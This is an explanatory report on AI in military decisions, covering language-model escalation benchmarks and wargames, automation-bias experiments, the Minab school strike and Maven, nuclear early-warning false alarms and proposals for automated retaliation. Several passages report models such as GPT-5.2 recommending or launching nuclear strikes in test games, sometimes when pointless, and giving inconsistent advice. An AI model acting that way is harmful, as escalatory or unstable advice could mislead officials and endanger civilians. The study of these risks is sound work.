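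Neither benchmark includes human answers. For the nuclear one, Jensen and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would need a wide range of experts because experts disagree so much, and they recommend such a comparison for future research. The multiple-choice format also leaves out much of what advisers do. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the topics, the alternatives the models offered mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

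### The same model, different answers

A model can give different advice when asked the same question again. In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shrivastava and colleagues, which found that rewording the prompt of a crisis simulation, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. More consistent models are not necessarily more cautious, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

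Adding statements that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference to the other five models.

Language can matter much more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise one side in a board game between two invented nations. It was the last round, and only that side had nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game at once, and the other side could not retaliate. The model's side was losing badly in one version and level with its opponent in another. In a third, it was about to win anyway, so a launch was pointless.

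Even in this third version, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. When Touchent put the same question in Japanese, Sonnet's rate fell to zero, and when the two sides were level it fell from 93 to 17 per cent. He then kept the prompt in English but told Sonnet which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese.

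Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims of the bomb, and that reasoning in Japanese draws on those associations. Sonnet did write about moral costs and lost lives in Japanese, though the prompt mentioned neither. But Touchent could not inspect the models' training data, and the explanation would not cover all nine models, since those that nearly always launched in English did so in Japanese too. A second result, at least as important for anyone who hopes to test such systems, is that telling Sonnet to write out its analysis in English more than doubled its launch rate. The rate had been 40 per cent in the English runs with no instruction about its reasoning.

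GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results. In the nuclear benchmark, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. In Payne's tournament, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of the six sides it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. In Touchent's game, it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, whichever side was winning and whichever language he used. The set-up of a test evidently affects the result too much for any single rate to describe the model.

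### What the games can tell a government

Critics can argue that these experiments mostly show models following instructions. Touchent told the model that its leaders "expect you to WIN", did not mention civilians and wrote the prompt so that launching was the best move. He presented the problem as a game partly because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. A high launch rate under those conditions is weak evidence that models are inclined towards war.

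Rivera and colleagues expect armed forces to give their models goals and background too. This partly answers the critics, because a real prompt may resemble a game prompt more than they assume. Suppose Ostra's defence staff ask for the option most likely to secure the dam, but forget to mention that Ostra also wants to avoid a wider war. A human staff officer would take that second aim for granted. Touchent's results suggest that some models would not, or would do so only in some languages. This risk exists even if the model has no lasting preference for force. Better instructions would reduce it, but GPT-3.5's response to an order to avoid escalation shows that somebody would have to test them.

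Researchers also disagree about whether further training can fix the problem. Jensen and colleagues concluded from the 2025 benchmark that governments should evaluate models for particular tasks and correct their biases through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. They criticised alarmist predictions that lacked evidence, and pointed to a study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation in a wargame. Lamparth and colleagues reply that fine-tuning makes some choices more likely and others less so but can't guarantee any of them. Each position seems right but incomplete. A lower rate of bad advice would help an office that asks hundreds of minor questions a week, but it would be much less reassuring to a cabinet that consulted the model only once, about a war.

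These models also become outdated quickly. The two nuclear studies of August 2026 tested none released after the middle of that year, and most of the earlier models are no longer in use. Because each study used its own test, comparing their results can't show whether newer models are more or less inclined to escalate. A ministry would add its own instructions, documents and software to a model, and Jensen and colleagues warn that the resulting system may behave differently from the unmodified models in their benchmark.

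The largest gap is probably between commanding and advising. In the games that Rivera and Payne designed, the model's choice took effect at once. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and the more likely role is the one in Ostra, where a model drafts an assessment or compares options. Its leanings would then matter only as far as officials accepted its advice, which depends on how carefully people check it.

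Inconsistency may be a more serious fault in an adviser than a high average level of aggression. An official who knows that a model always exaggerates threats can allow for it, but can't do so when the advice changes from one run to the next. Inconsistency also helps anyone looking for a pretext. The minister in Ostra had to keep changing the settings of a forecast until it predicted an attack, whereas with a language model she could repeat the same question until it did.

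## Do people check what the machine tells them?

Automation bias, which can let a model's bad advice affect a decision, takes two forms. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, as Ostra's gunners would if they returned fire because a program had labelled a quarry blast as a mortar. They make an error of omission when they do nothing because the machine raised no alarm, as Ostra's analysts would if they ignored a column of trucks that their software hadn't flagged. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a program's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

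Better machines can make people check less. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when their software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a program is wrong about one target in ten, and wary reviewers catch 80 per cent of its mistakes, so mistakes get through on 2 per cent of all targets. An upgrade cuts the program's errors to one in a hundred, but the reviewers relax and catch only 10 per cent of them. Mistakes now get through on 0.9 per cent of targets. The army was right to buy the upgrade, but it can no longer rely on its reviewers as a safeguard.

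### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

The largest experiment on this question used a task that a junior soldier might do. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, ten pictures of aircraft each. People had ten seconds, or seven in the harder rounds, to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. In all but about one round in nine, a teammate then offered an opinion, and they could keep or change their answer. The researchers varied at random whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right.

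People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got advice. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it would have contradicted a person's first answer in about half of those rounds, however good the person was at the task. If hardly anyone abandoned an answer that matched the advice, people gave way in nearly half of all disagreements.

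People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. The estimated chance of switching answers after advice from an algorithm was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. People also followed a human adviser more readily than an algorithm when the adviser was well tested, but preferred the algorithm when the adviser was still in testing.

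The experiment is better evidence about who defers to machines than about whether they defer too much. In five practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 right. That is 53 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin, and people who are more or less guessing lose nothing by copying an adviser with a good reputation.

### Future officers and serving soldiers

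In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on rounds in which the algorithm gave the advice and the task was easy enough to settle with a careful look. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, attitudes to AI, background in AI and skill at the task.

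The cadets also switched more often when told the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told it wasn't (4.6 per cent), while the civilians switched at almost the same rate either way. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped, though they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and the civilians had been surveyed three years earlier.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of rounds, about the same as the civilians, and conclude that distrust was the more common fault. But the 44 per cent seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and kept the answer. The cadets played five easier rounds each, and the algorithm advised them in about four-ninths of those, or about 524 rounds. The percentages are shares of 516 rounds, nearly the same number, so they must include rounds in which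 the algorithm agreed with the cadet.

The advice was right in about 258 of those rounds, and cadets switched to the right answer in about 29. They had scored 77 per cent in practice. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they started with a wrong answer in about 60 of the 258 and accepted the correction in about half of those. On the same assumption, they abandoned a right answer after wrong advice about one time in ten. Under time pressure they probably started wrong more often, which would mean they accepted a smaller share of the corrections. These rough estimates still support the conclusion that cadets were more likely to refuse good advice than to take bad advice, but the 44 per cent doesn't measure how often they refused help they needed.

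*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to real operations. The researchers ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants distrusted it less and weighed its advice more thoughtfully.

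These results are evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically follow a machine's advice. But the participants weren't under pressure to supply targets for an air campaign, where hesitating could delay strikes. The two aircraft studies also asked people for their own answer before giving them the advice. An officer whose screen already shows a hostile symbol hasn't formed a judgment first, and may accept the machine's more easily.

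### USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian warplanes also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and got no reply to its radio warnings. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the plane climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. The captain fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

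Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of algorithm aversion because, in their account, Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own wrong judgement. That may oversimplify what happened, since a sailor who misreads an altitude during a gunfight hasn't considered what the system reported and rejected it. The case does show that correct data on a ship's screens may not be enough to prevent a mistake if the people reading it already expect an attack.

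During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, less than two weeks later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot battery has to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy ones, and aircraft from incoming missiles. Horowitz and Kahn blame the two accidents partly on failures in its automated tracking and its system for recognising friendly aircraft. The automated aid made the first error. The army's established practice of defaulting to the automated settings let the problem continue, human mistakes added to it, and nobody overruled the system in time.

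An order to trust the machine more might have saved Flight 655, but it would not have helped the three airmen. It could also have been disastrous in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov rightly disbelieved a warning of missile attack. Training that corrects one error, whether too much trust or too little, may not correct the other. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their cadets, who were less likely than civilians to accept bad advice but no more likely to accept good advice.

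### Lavender and the rules commanders set

The Patriot crews were following their organisation's normal practice, which is a different problem from individual operators being gullible. The same distinction is central to the dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers approved its suggestions after checking them for only seconds. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

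Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. If so, an experiment on individual analysts would have missed the problem. An analyst ordered to accept every match above a certain score is doing as he was told, even if the score is poor evidence. The question is then who chose the threshold and what they knew about its error rate.

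### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the compound of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which draws on an investigation by Bloomberg. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* gives the Iranian authorities' higher figures of 175 dead, including 168 schoolgirls. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 dead in all, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials. The figure of 168 is the total in one account and the number of girls in the other, so somebody has probably confused the two.

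President Trump blamed the Iranian military without offering evidence, although missile debris at the site came from an American weapon. According to Bloomberg, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

American planners were using the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds under a $1.3 billion contract. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. It classifies objects, suggests targets and recommends weapons, and planners can then assemble a strike by clicking and dragging. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude model through Maven during the war.

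Reporters disagree about what Claude does. Military Times describes it as ranking targets by strategic importance and drafting a legal justification for each strike. Albergotti (2026) writes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that it scans and summarises documents. The difference matters because, although a summary can leave out the one line that mentions a school, a model that ranks targets also influences which ones pilots and missile crews attack first.

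### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International studied satellite images and found that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and a commercial image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website.

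Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019. According to Bloomberg's sources, the analysts recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main target database, which still listed the site as an IRGC facility. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had relied on a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which was older but showed a playground. The officials may have had a lower-quality image, or one of the dates may be wrong.

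The base was a fixed target, and planners choose such targets long in advance. Former military leaders described the usual procedure to Albergotti. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones, pixel by pixel. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab, but reviewers who had only the old description would have had little reason to do so.

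Albergotti's sources therefore blamed human analysts, who they said had missed the changes or failed to enter them in the right database. They said AI was used mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that an internet search could have prevented the disaster.

### What the Pentagon inquiry reportedly found

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an account of the Pentagon's investigation, based on interviews with more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials. According to a summary in Hindustan Times, the officials said that the intelligence was out of date, that the government had cut the staff who work on protecting civilians, and that the administration's order for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. They also said that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it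 to flag old or inconsistent intelligence.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it built new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and find inconsistencies human reviewers might have missed.

If the officials are right, Maven may have worked exactly as Palantir designed it, and the staff were counting on a check that it didn't perform, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had feared. That would be an error of omission, because the staff took the lack of a warning as reassurance rather than acting on a false alarm. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not measure such errors, because participants only responded to advice, so the encouraging results from West Point are of little use in judging what happened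 at Minab.

Bloomberg's account is also compatible with most of Albergotti's. Both trace the original mistake to people who had failed to update a record, and Bloomberg's sources add a reason why nobody caught it later. The two accounts differ on how much AI contributed, and there is little evidence to settle this. Officials under investigation may prefer to blame software, and Palantir has a commercial interest in defending it. The one expert Albergotti quotes by name, Jack Shanahan, was the founding director of Project Maven, though he too warned of people "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

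Some headlines went further than the reporting. NDTV's attributed the strike to an AI "kill chain", but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that nothing published so far establishes that an AI system chose the school. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. The Pentagon has not released its full investigation, which might answer both questions and show whether Maven suggested or ranked the site and what the last reviewer saw on the screen.

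The legal finding does not depend on those answers, because it concerns what the United States did, and a state is responsible for its forces whichever tools they use. A UN-backed fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. It examined the strike in Minab and another in Lamerd that killed 22 people. Its report is not binding, though prosecutors might use it later.

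### Twenty-nine minutes for each target

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Suppose, to give a sense of scale, that 20 teams (an invented number) split 1,000 targets and worked around the clock. Each team would have 50 targets to check in 24 hours, or about 29 minutes for each. If a proper check took four hours, the army would need 167 teams to finish in the same time.

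Dividing the time equally among targets is a poor use of it. If the teams spent ten minutes on each of 900 routine targets, they would have 198 minutes for each of the other 100. But someone has to identify which 100 are doubtful, and some of Central Command's staff reportedly assumed Maven was doing this.

The sum understates the time available to review fixed targets such as the Minab base, which planners had prepared long before the war. More time may also be the wrong remedy, because a reviewer who spends 29 hours on the same database entry and old photograph will reach the same conclusion as one who spends 29 minutes. The reviewers needed a source that didn't depend on the database. If an internet search takes two minutes, each of the 20 teams could search for its share of the 1,000 sites in an hour and 40 minutes. A search doesn't always find a school, but Reuters found this one in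 Iranian business listings.

Maven made it possible to prepare so many strikes quickly, but the haste also came from the administration's decision to carry them out at once. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that policymakers have given decision-support tools little scrutiny because they wrongly assume the tools leave human judgement intact. A person still approves each target, but how much time and information they have depends on decisions made much higher up.

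### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

Minab was a mistake in fighting a war that had already begun, but an incident from the spring of 2026 bears more directly on the decision to use force. According to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, which attributes the account to the Pentagon, an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly flagged a Chinese vessel as carrying nuclear weapons components, and American forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, said that, judging by public reports, an analyst seemed to have used a chatbot to help write the intelligence report.

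The story should be treated with caution because the article is built around an interview with an executive who sells competing military software. But it describes an ordinary way for AI to bring two countries close to a clash. In it, an analyst wanted help with a report, and nobody had approved a machine to choose targets. Such a report looks like any other by the time it reaches a commander, who may not know that it contains a machine's work that needs checking. Other governments would most like to know how somebody caught the mistake. They can copy the procedure if an official checked the ship's cargo against a separate source, but not if the mistake was caught by luck.

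Chatbots may also be harder to doubt than a label on a picture of an aircraft. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, much as if they had been shown only evidence that they were right. A minister who half believes that Vell will attack could become certain after discussing it with such a chatbot for an hour.

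No experiment described here put a head of government in that position. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey experiment on what leads members of the US military to trust AI in strategic decisions, and notes that this had been unclear. Stated trust is only a partial guide to what people do, because someone who claims to be sceptical may still accept a well-written assessment at five in the morning.

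Ostra could easily borrow one feature of the aircraft experiments. Two analysts would write down what they think caused the explosions, and how sure they are, before they see the program's label. Both might be wrong, but they would have their own answers to defend, and the prime minister would hear about any disagreement with the program before she decided.

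## Can nuclear warning and response be automated safely?

Officers who receive warning of a nuclear attack have only minutes to assess it, while Ostra's prime minister had nearly three hours in which somebody could have checked the program's label. A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast may take less than half as long. Infrared satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust about a minute after launch. Duty officers then have roughly three minutes to say how confident they are that the attack is real. If they can't rule it out, they connect the president to a conference with senior commanders, who describe the attack and the possible responses. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, estimated that the president might then have about six minutes to choose. Land-based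 missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after the order.

Ground radars detect a missile only once it has risen above their horizon, several minutes after the satellites do. American officers want data from both because the two kinds of sensor work differently, so the same fault is unlikely to affect both. Computers already do most of the detecting. AI could also help assess a warning and brief the president, which might leave her more of the 30 minutes to decide. A state could go further and let software order the response.

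The six-minute limit exists because the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before an enemy can destroy them. A president confident that enough submarines would survive could wait to see whether any warheads exploded before responding.

### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, showed a large number of Soviet missiles on their way. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon, at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces and at a reserve command post. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Within about six minutes, officers had contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that their operators had seen nothing. Test data simulating a Soviet attack had got into the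 live warning system and appeared at all four command posts, so their matching screens were not independent evidence of an attack.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. According to War on the Rocks, he did so mainly because five missiles were suspiciously few for an American attack and ground radars had not picked them up. He also distrusted the system because it was new. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

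Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that if Petrov had reported an attack, Soviet leaders could have ordered retaliation immediately. That is possible but far from certain, because the radars would still have found nothing and other officers stood between him and the leadership. Petrov later said he had thought the warning was about as likely to be real as false. A program set to pass on any warning at least 50 per cent likely to be real might have passed on this one.

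Petrov's argument from the small number of missiles would not have helped at NORAD in 1979, because the test there imitated a large attack. A separate check of the sensors showed that alarm to be false. A programmer could also program a computer to treat an attack of five missiles as a probable false alarm, but an enemy who found out might then launch five missiles first.

### What an alarm is worth

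Suppose a real attack comes on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days it will produce about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.99 correct ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct. Even with this accuracy, a system that launched missiles at every alarm would probably start a nuclear war by mistake within a few years.

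This is the base-rate problem. When an event is very rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack, but they make it possible to compare improvements.

| What changes | Chance that an alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| The system detects every real attack | 1% |
| False alarms become ten times rarer | 9% |
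| A second, equally good sensor must agree, and its errors are independent | 91% |
| The same, but one false alarm in 100 fools both sensors | 47% |
| The original system, when an attack comes on one day in 100 | 91% |

Detecting more real attacks makes almost no difference to how likely an alarm is to be real. Reducing false alarms helps, and adding a second sensor helps much more, provided that the two rarely fail together. An AI program that combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment might find inconsistencies that officers had missed, but an error in the program could also cancel the benefit of having two sensors.

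Most current work on AI in early warning aims to reduce false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare a suspected launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. A program that looks for odd readings might have caught the reflections behind the 1983 false alarm, but it would have been less useful in the 1979 false alarm, when the sensors were working properly.

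Agahi points out that detecting a launch is different from knowing whether it is a threat. In January 1995 Russian radar operators correctly detected a large rocket rising off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the operators. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket came down well away from Russia. A better sensor would only have made the operators surer that they were looking at a rocket, when they needed Norway's notice to know that it was not a threat.

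The data also include no real nuclear missile attacks, because no country has ever launched one. Engineers can test a program on thousands of missile tests and space launches, but nobody could measure the 99 per cent detection rate in the example.

The last row of the table is the most troubling. The sensors are the same, but an attack is more likely in a severe crisis, so the same alarm is more credible. Petrov's reasoning still helps. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing five missiles then divides the odds of a real attack by 50, and its probability falls from 91 per cent to 17. That is low enough to justify waiting for the radars, though a government that expected to lose its missiles within minutes might not feel able to wait.

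### The Soviet program that estimated the danger

An officer judging an alarm needs some idea of how likely an attack was before it sounded. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, tried to get one from a computer. According to the CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), the KGB's foreign intelligence directorate prepared an estimate in early 1981 using a program it had developed several years earlier. The estimate was that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. A worldwide search for signs of an American first strike followed. The search and the program shared a name, RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack.

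The Soviet model used a database of more than 40,000 weighted elements to look for unstable political situations. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* takes this figure from a 1990 review by an American intelligence advisory board. The review described the Soviets as "highly dependent on a computer model" during the scare. People had to choose the weights and could not check them against past surprise nuclear attacks, because there had been none.

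KGB officers abroad collected much of the information. Moscow told its London office to count the lit windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and to watch for a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors were unpaid. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues reported alarming signs they did not believe in because Moscow had asked for them, so the intelligence Moscow received reflected its own fears. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise think the data were selective and confirmed what Soviet officials already believed about American aggressiveness. They think this bias contributed to the scare of November 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to a higher state of readiness during Able Archer, a NATO nuclear exercise.

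A Soviet general who trusted the model could have moved from the first row of the table to the last without receiving any new sensor readings. Modern software wouldn't fix this, because a language model that summarised ten thousand such reports would write more clearly than the KGB's program but wouldn't make the reports any more reliable.

It is hard to say how much the computer contributed to the scare, because American officials disagreed for years about whether Soviet leaders were really afraid. The Strategist's *America’s greatest intelligence failure?* reports that two secret assessments in 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the advisory board decided that the evidence did not support such a firm conclusion, and that it strongly indicated that at least some Soviet leaders were really afraid. Even if they were, their fear may have come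 first and led them to build RYAN.

Soviet leaders may also have wanted its warning so that they could strike first, the worst of the possible uses discussed earlier. Cables to KGB officers mentioned retaliation, but a historical article published by the CIA argues that the leaders were more interested in attacking new American missile sites before the missiles could be used.

### A machine that waited for explosions

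The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Officers had to switch it on. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

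Neither the 1979 alarm nor the 1983 one would have triggered a system like Perimeter, because nothing had exploded. Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if they were killed.

Perimeter also risked leaving an isolated officer to decide whether to start a war if a single nuclear explosion, from an accident or a terrorist attack, coincided with a communications failure. He might have assumed that the machine had already made the decision. Perimeter is semi-automatic because it relies on this officer, so it is weak evidence about how a fully automatic system would behave.

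Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in 2019 that the United States should have a similar system. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave too little time for the present system to respond. Their argument is strongest for a country whose retaliation depends on a few leaders and command posts surviving. It is weaker for a country with submarines at sea, although their crews must still receive an order.

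### Do automated threats frighten people more?

Perimeter was secret, so it could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to frighten American ones. A state might instead announce an automatic system to coerce an enemy. Threats against a nuclear-armed enemy are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite destruction. Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing away his steering wheel where the other driver can see it, because he can then no longer swerve. Schwartz and Horowitz wondered whether handing the launch decision to a computer would have the same effect.

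They tested this in three experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All participants first read a vague warning, then read that Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO defied him. In one version he would make the final decision himself, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

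The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the public, about 400 for each version. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a nuclear launch 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. Among them, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. But they also put the chance that Russia would launch by mistake, even if NATO held back, more than 13 points higher.

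Part of this result may have come from one sentence, which said that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 people. Participants still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz put the scenario to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read both versions. On average, the MPs put the chance of a nuclear launch at 38.5 per cent when Putin would decide and 39.1 per cent when the computer would. Their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly either. Yet support for crossing the line was about nine points lower when the threat was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates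 for a computer, with which nobody can bargain, or may have found it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down.

The MPs' answers matter more than the public's because politicians would make the decision, and those answers give only limited support to the steering-wheel theory. If MPs had believed the computer would keep Putin from backing down, they should have thought a launch more likely. Making the threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. Among the public in the first experiment, the share who thought a launch more likely than not rose from 35 to 56 per cent after an explicit threat, automated or not.

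The scenario also assumed that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on, which would be difficult in practice. Unlike a driver who visibly throws a steering wheel out of a car, a government could secretly add an off switch to its software, and an enemy who suspected this would have less reason to give in. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such uncertainty could weaken the threat. To remove it, a government would have to show a rival its most secret computers.

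Even if the threat were believable, its risks could outweigh its benefits. If Russia switched the system on for a 30-day crisis and it wrongly detected a NATO attack on one day in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent. The real false-alarm rate could be higher, because aircraft fly near borders all the time and are harder to interpret than ballistic missiles. The benefit to Russia would be something like the nine-point fall in support among MPs, which might not change what NATO did.

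Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident could itself persuade the other side to back down. That could work if backing down ended the crisis and Russia switched the system off. But if the computer might launch by mistake even when NATO obeys, NATO has less reason to obey. A coercer would want a machine that fires if and only if the enemy crosses the line, but the base-rate problem makes such a machine very hard to build. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, written for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call these systems "incredibly dangerous" but warn that states may be tempted to build them anyway.

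### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a person involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of the same pledge that year.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, then the senior White House official for arms control, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that this statement was much simpler and less expansive than the American one. He wouldn't call it an agreement, because it was only the same sentence appearing in both governments' accounts of a meeting. According to a 2026 Lawfare podcast, President Trump was not known to have rescinded it.

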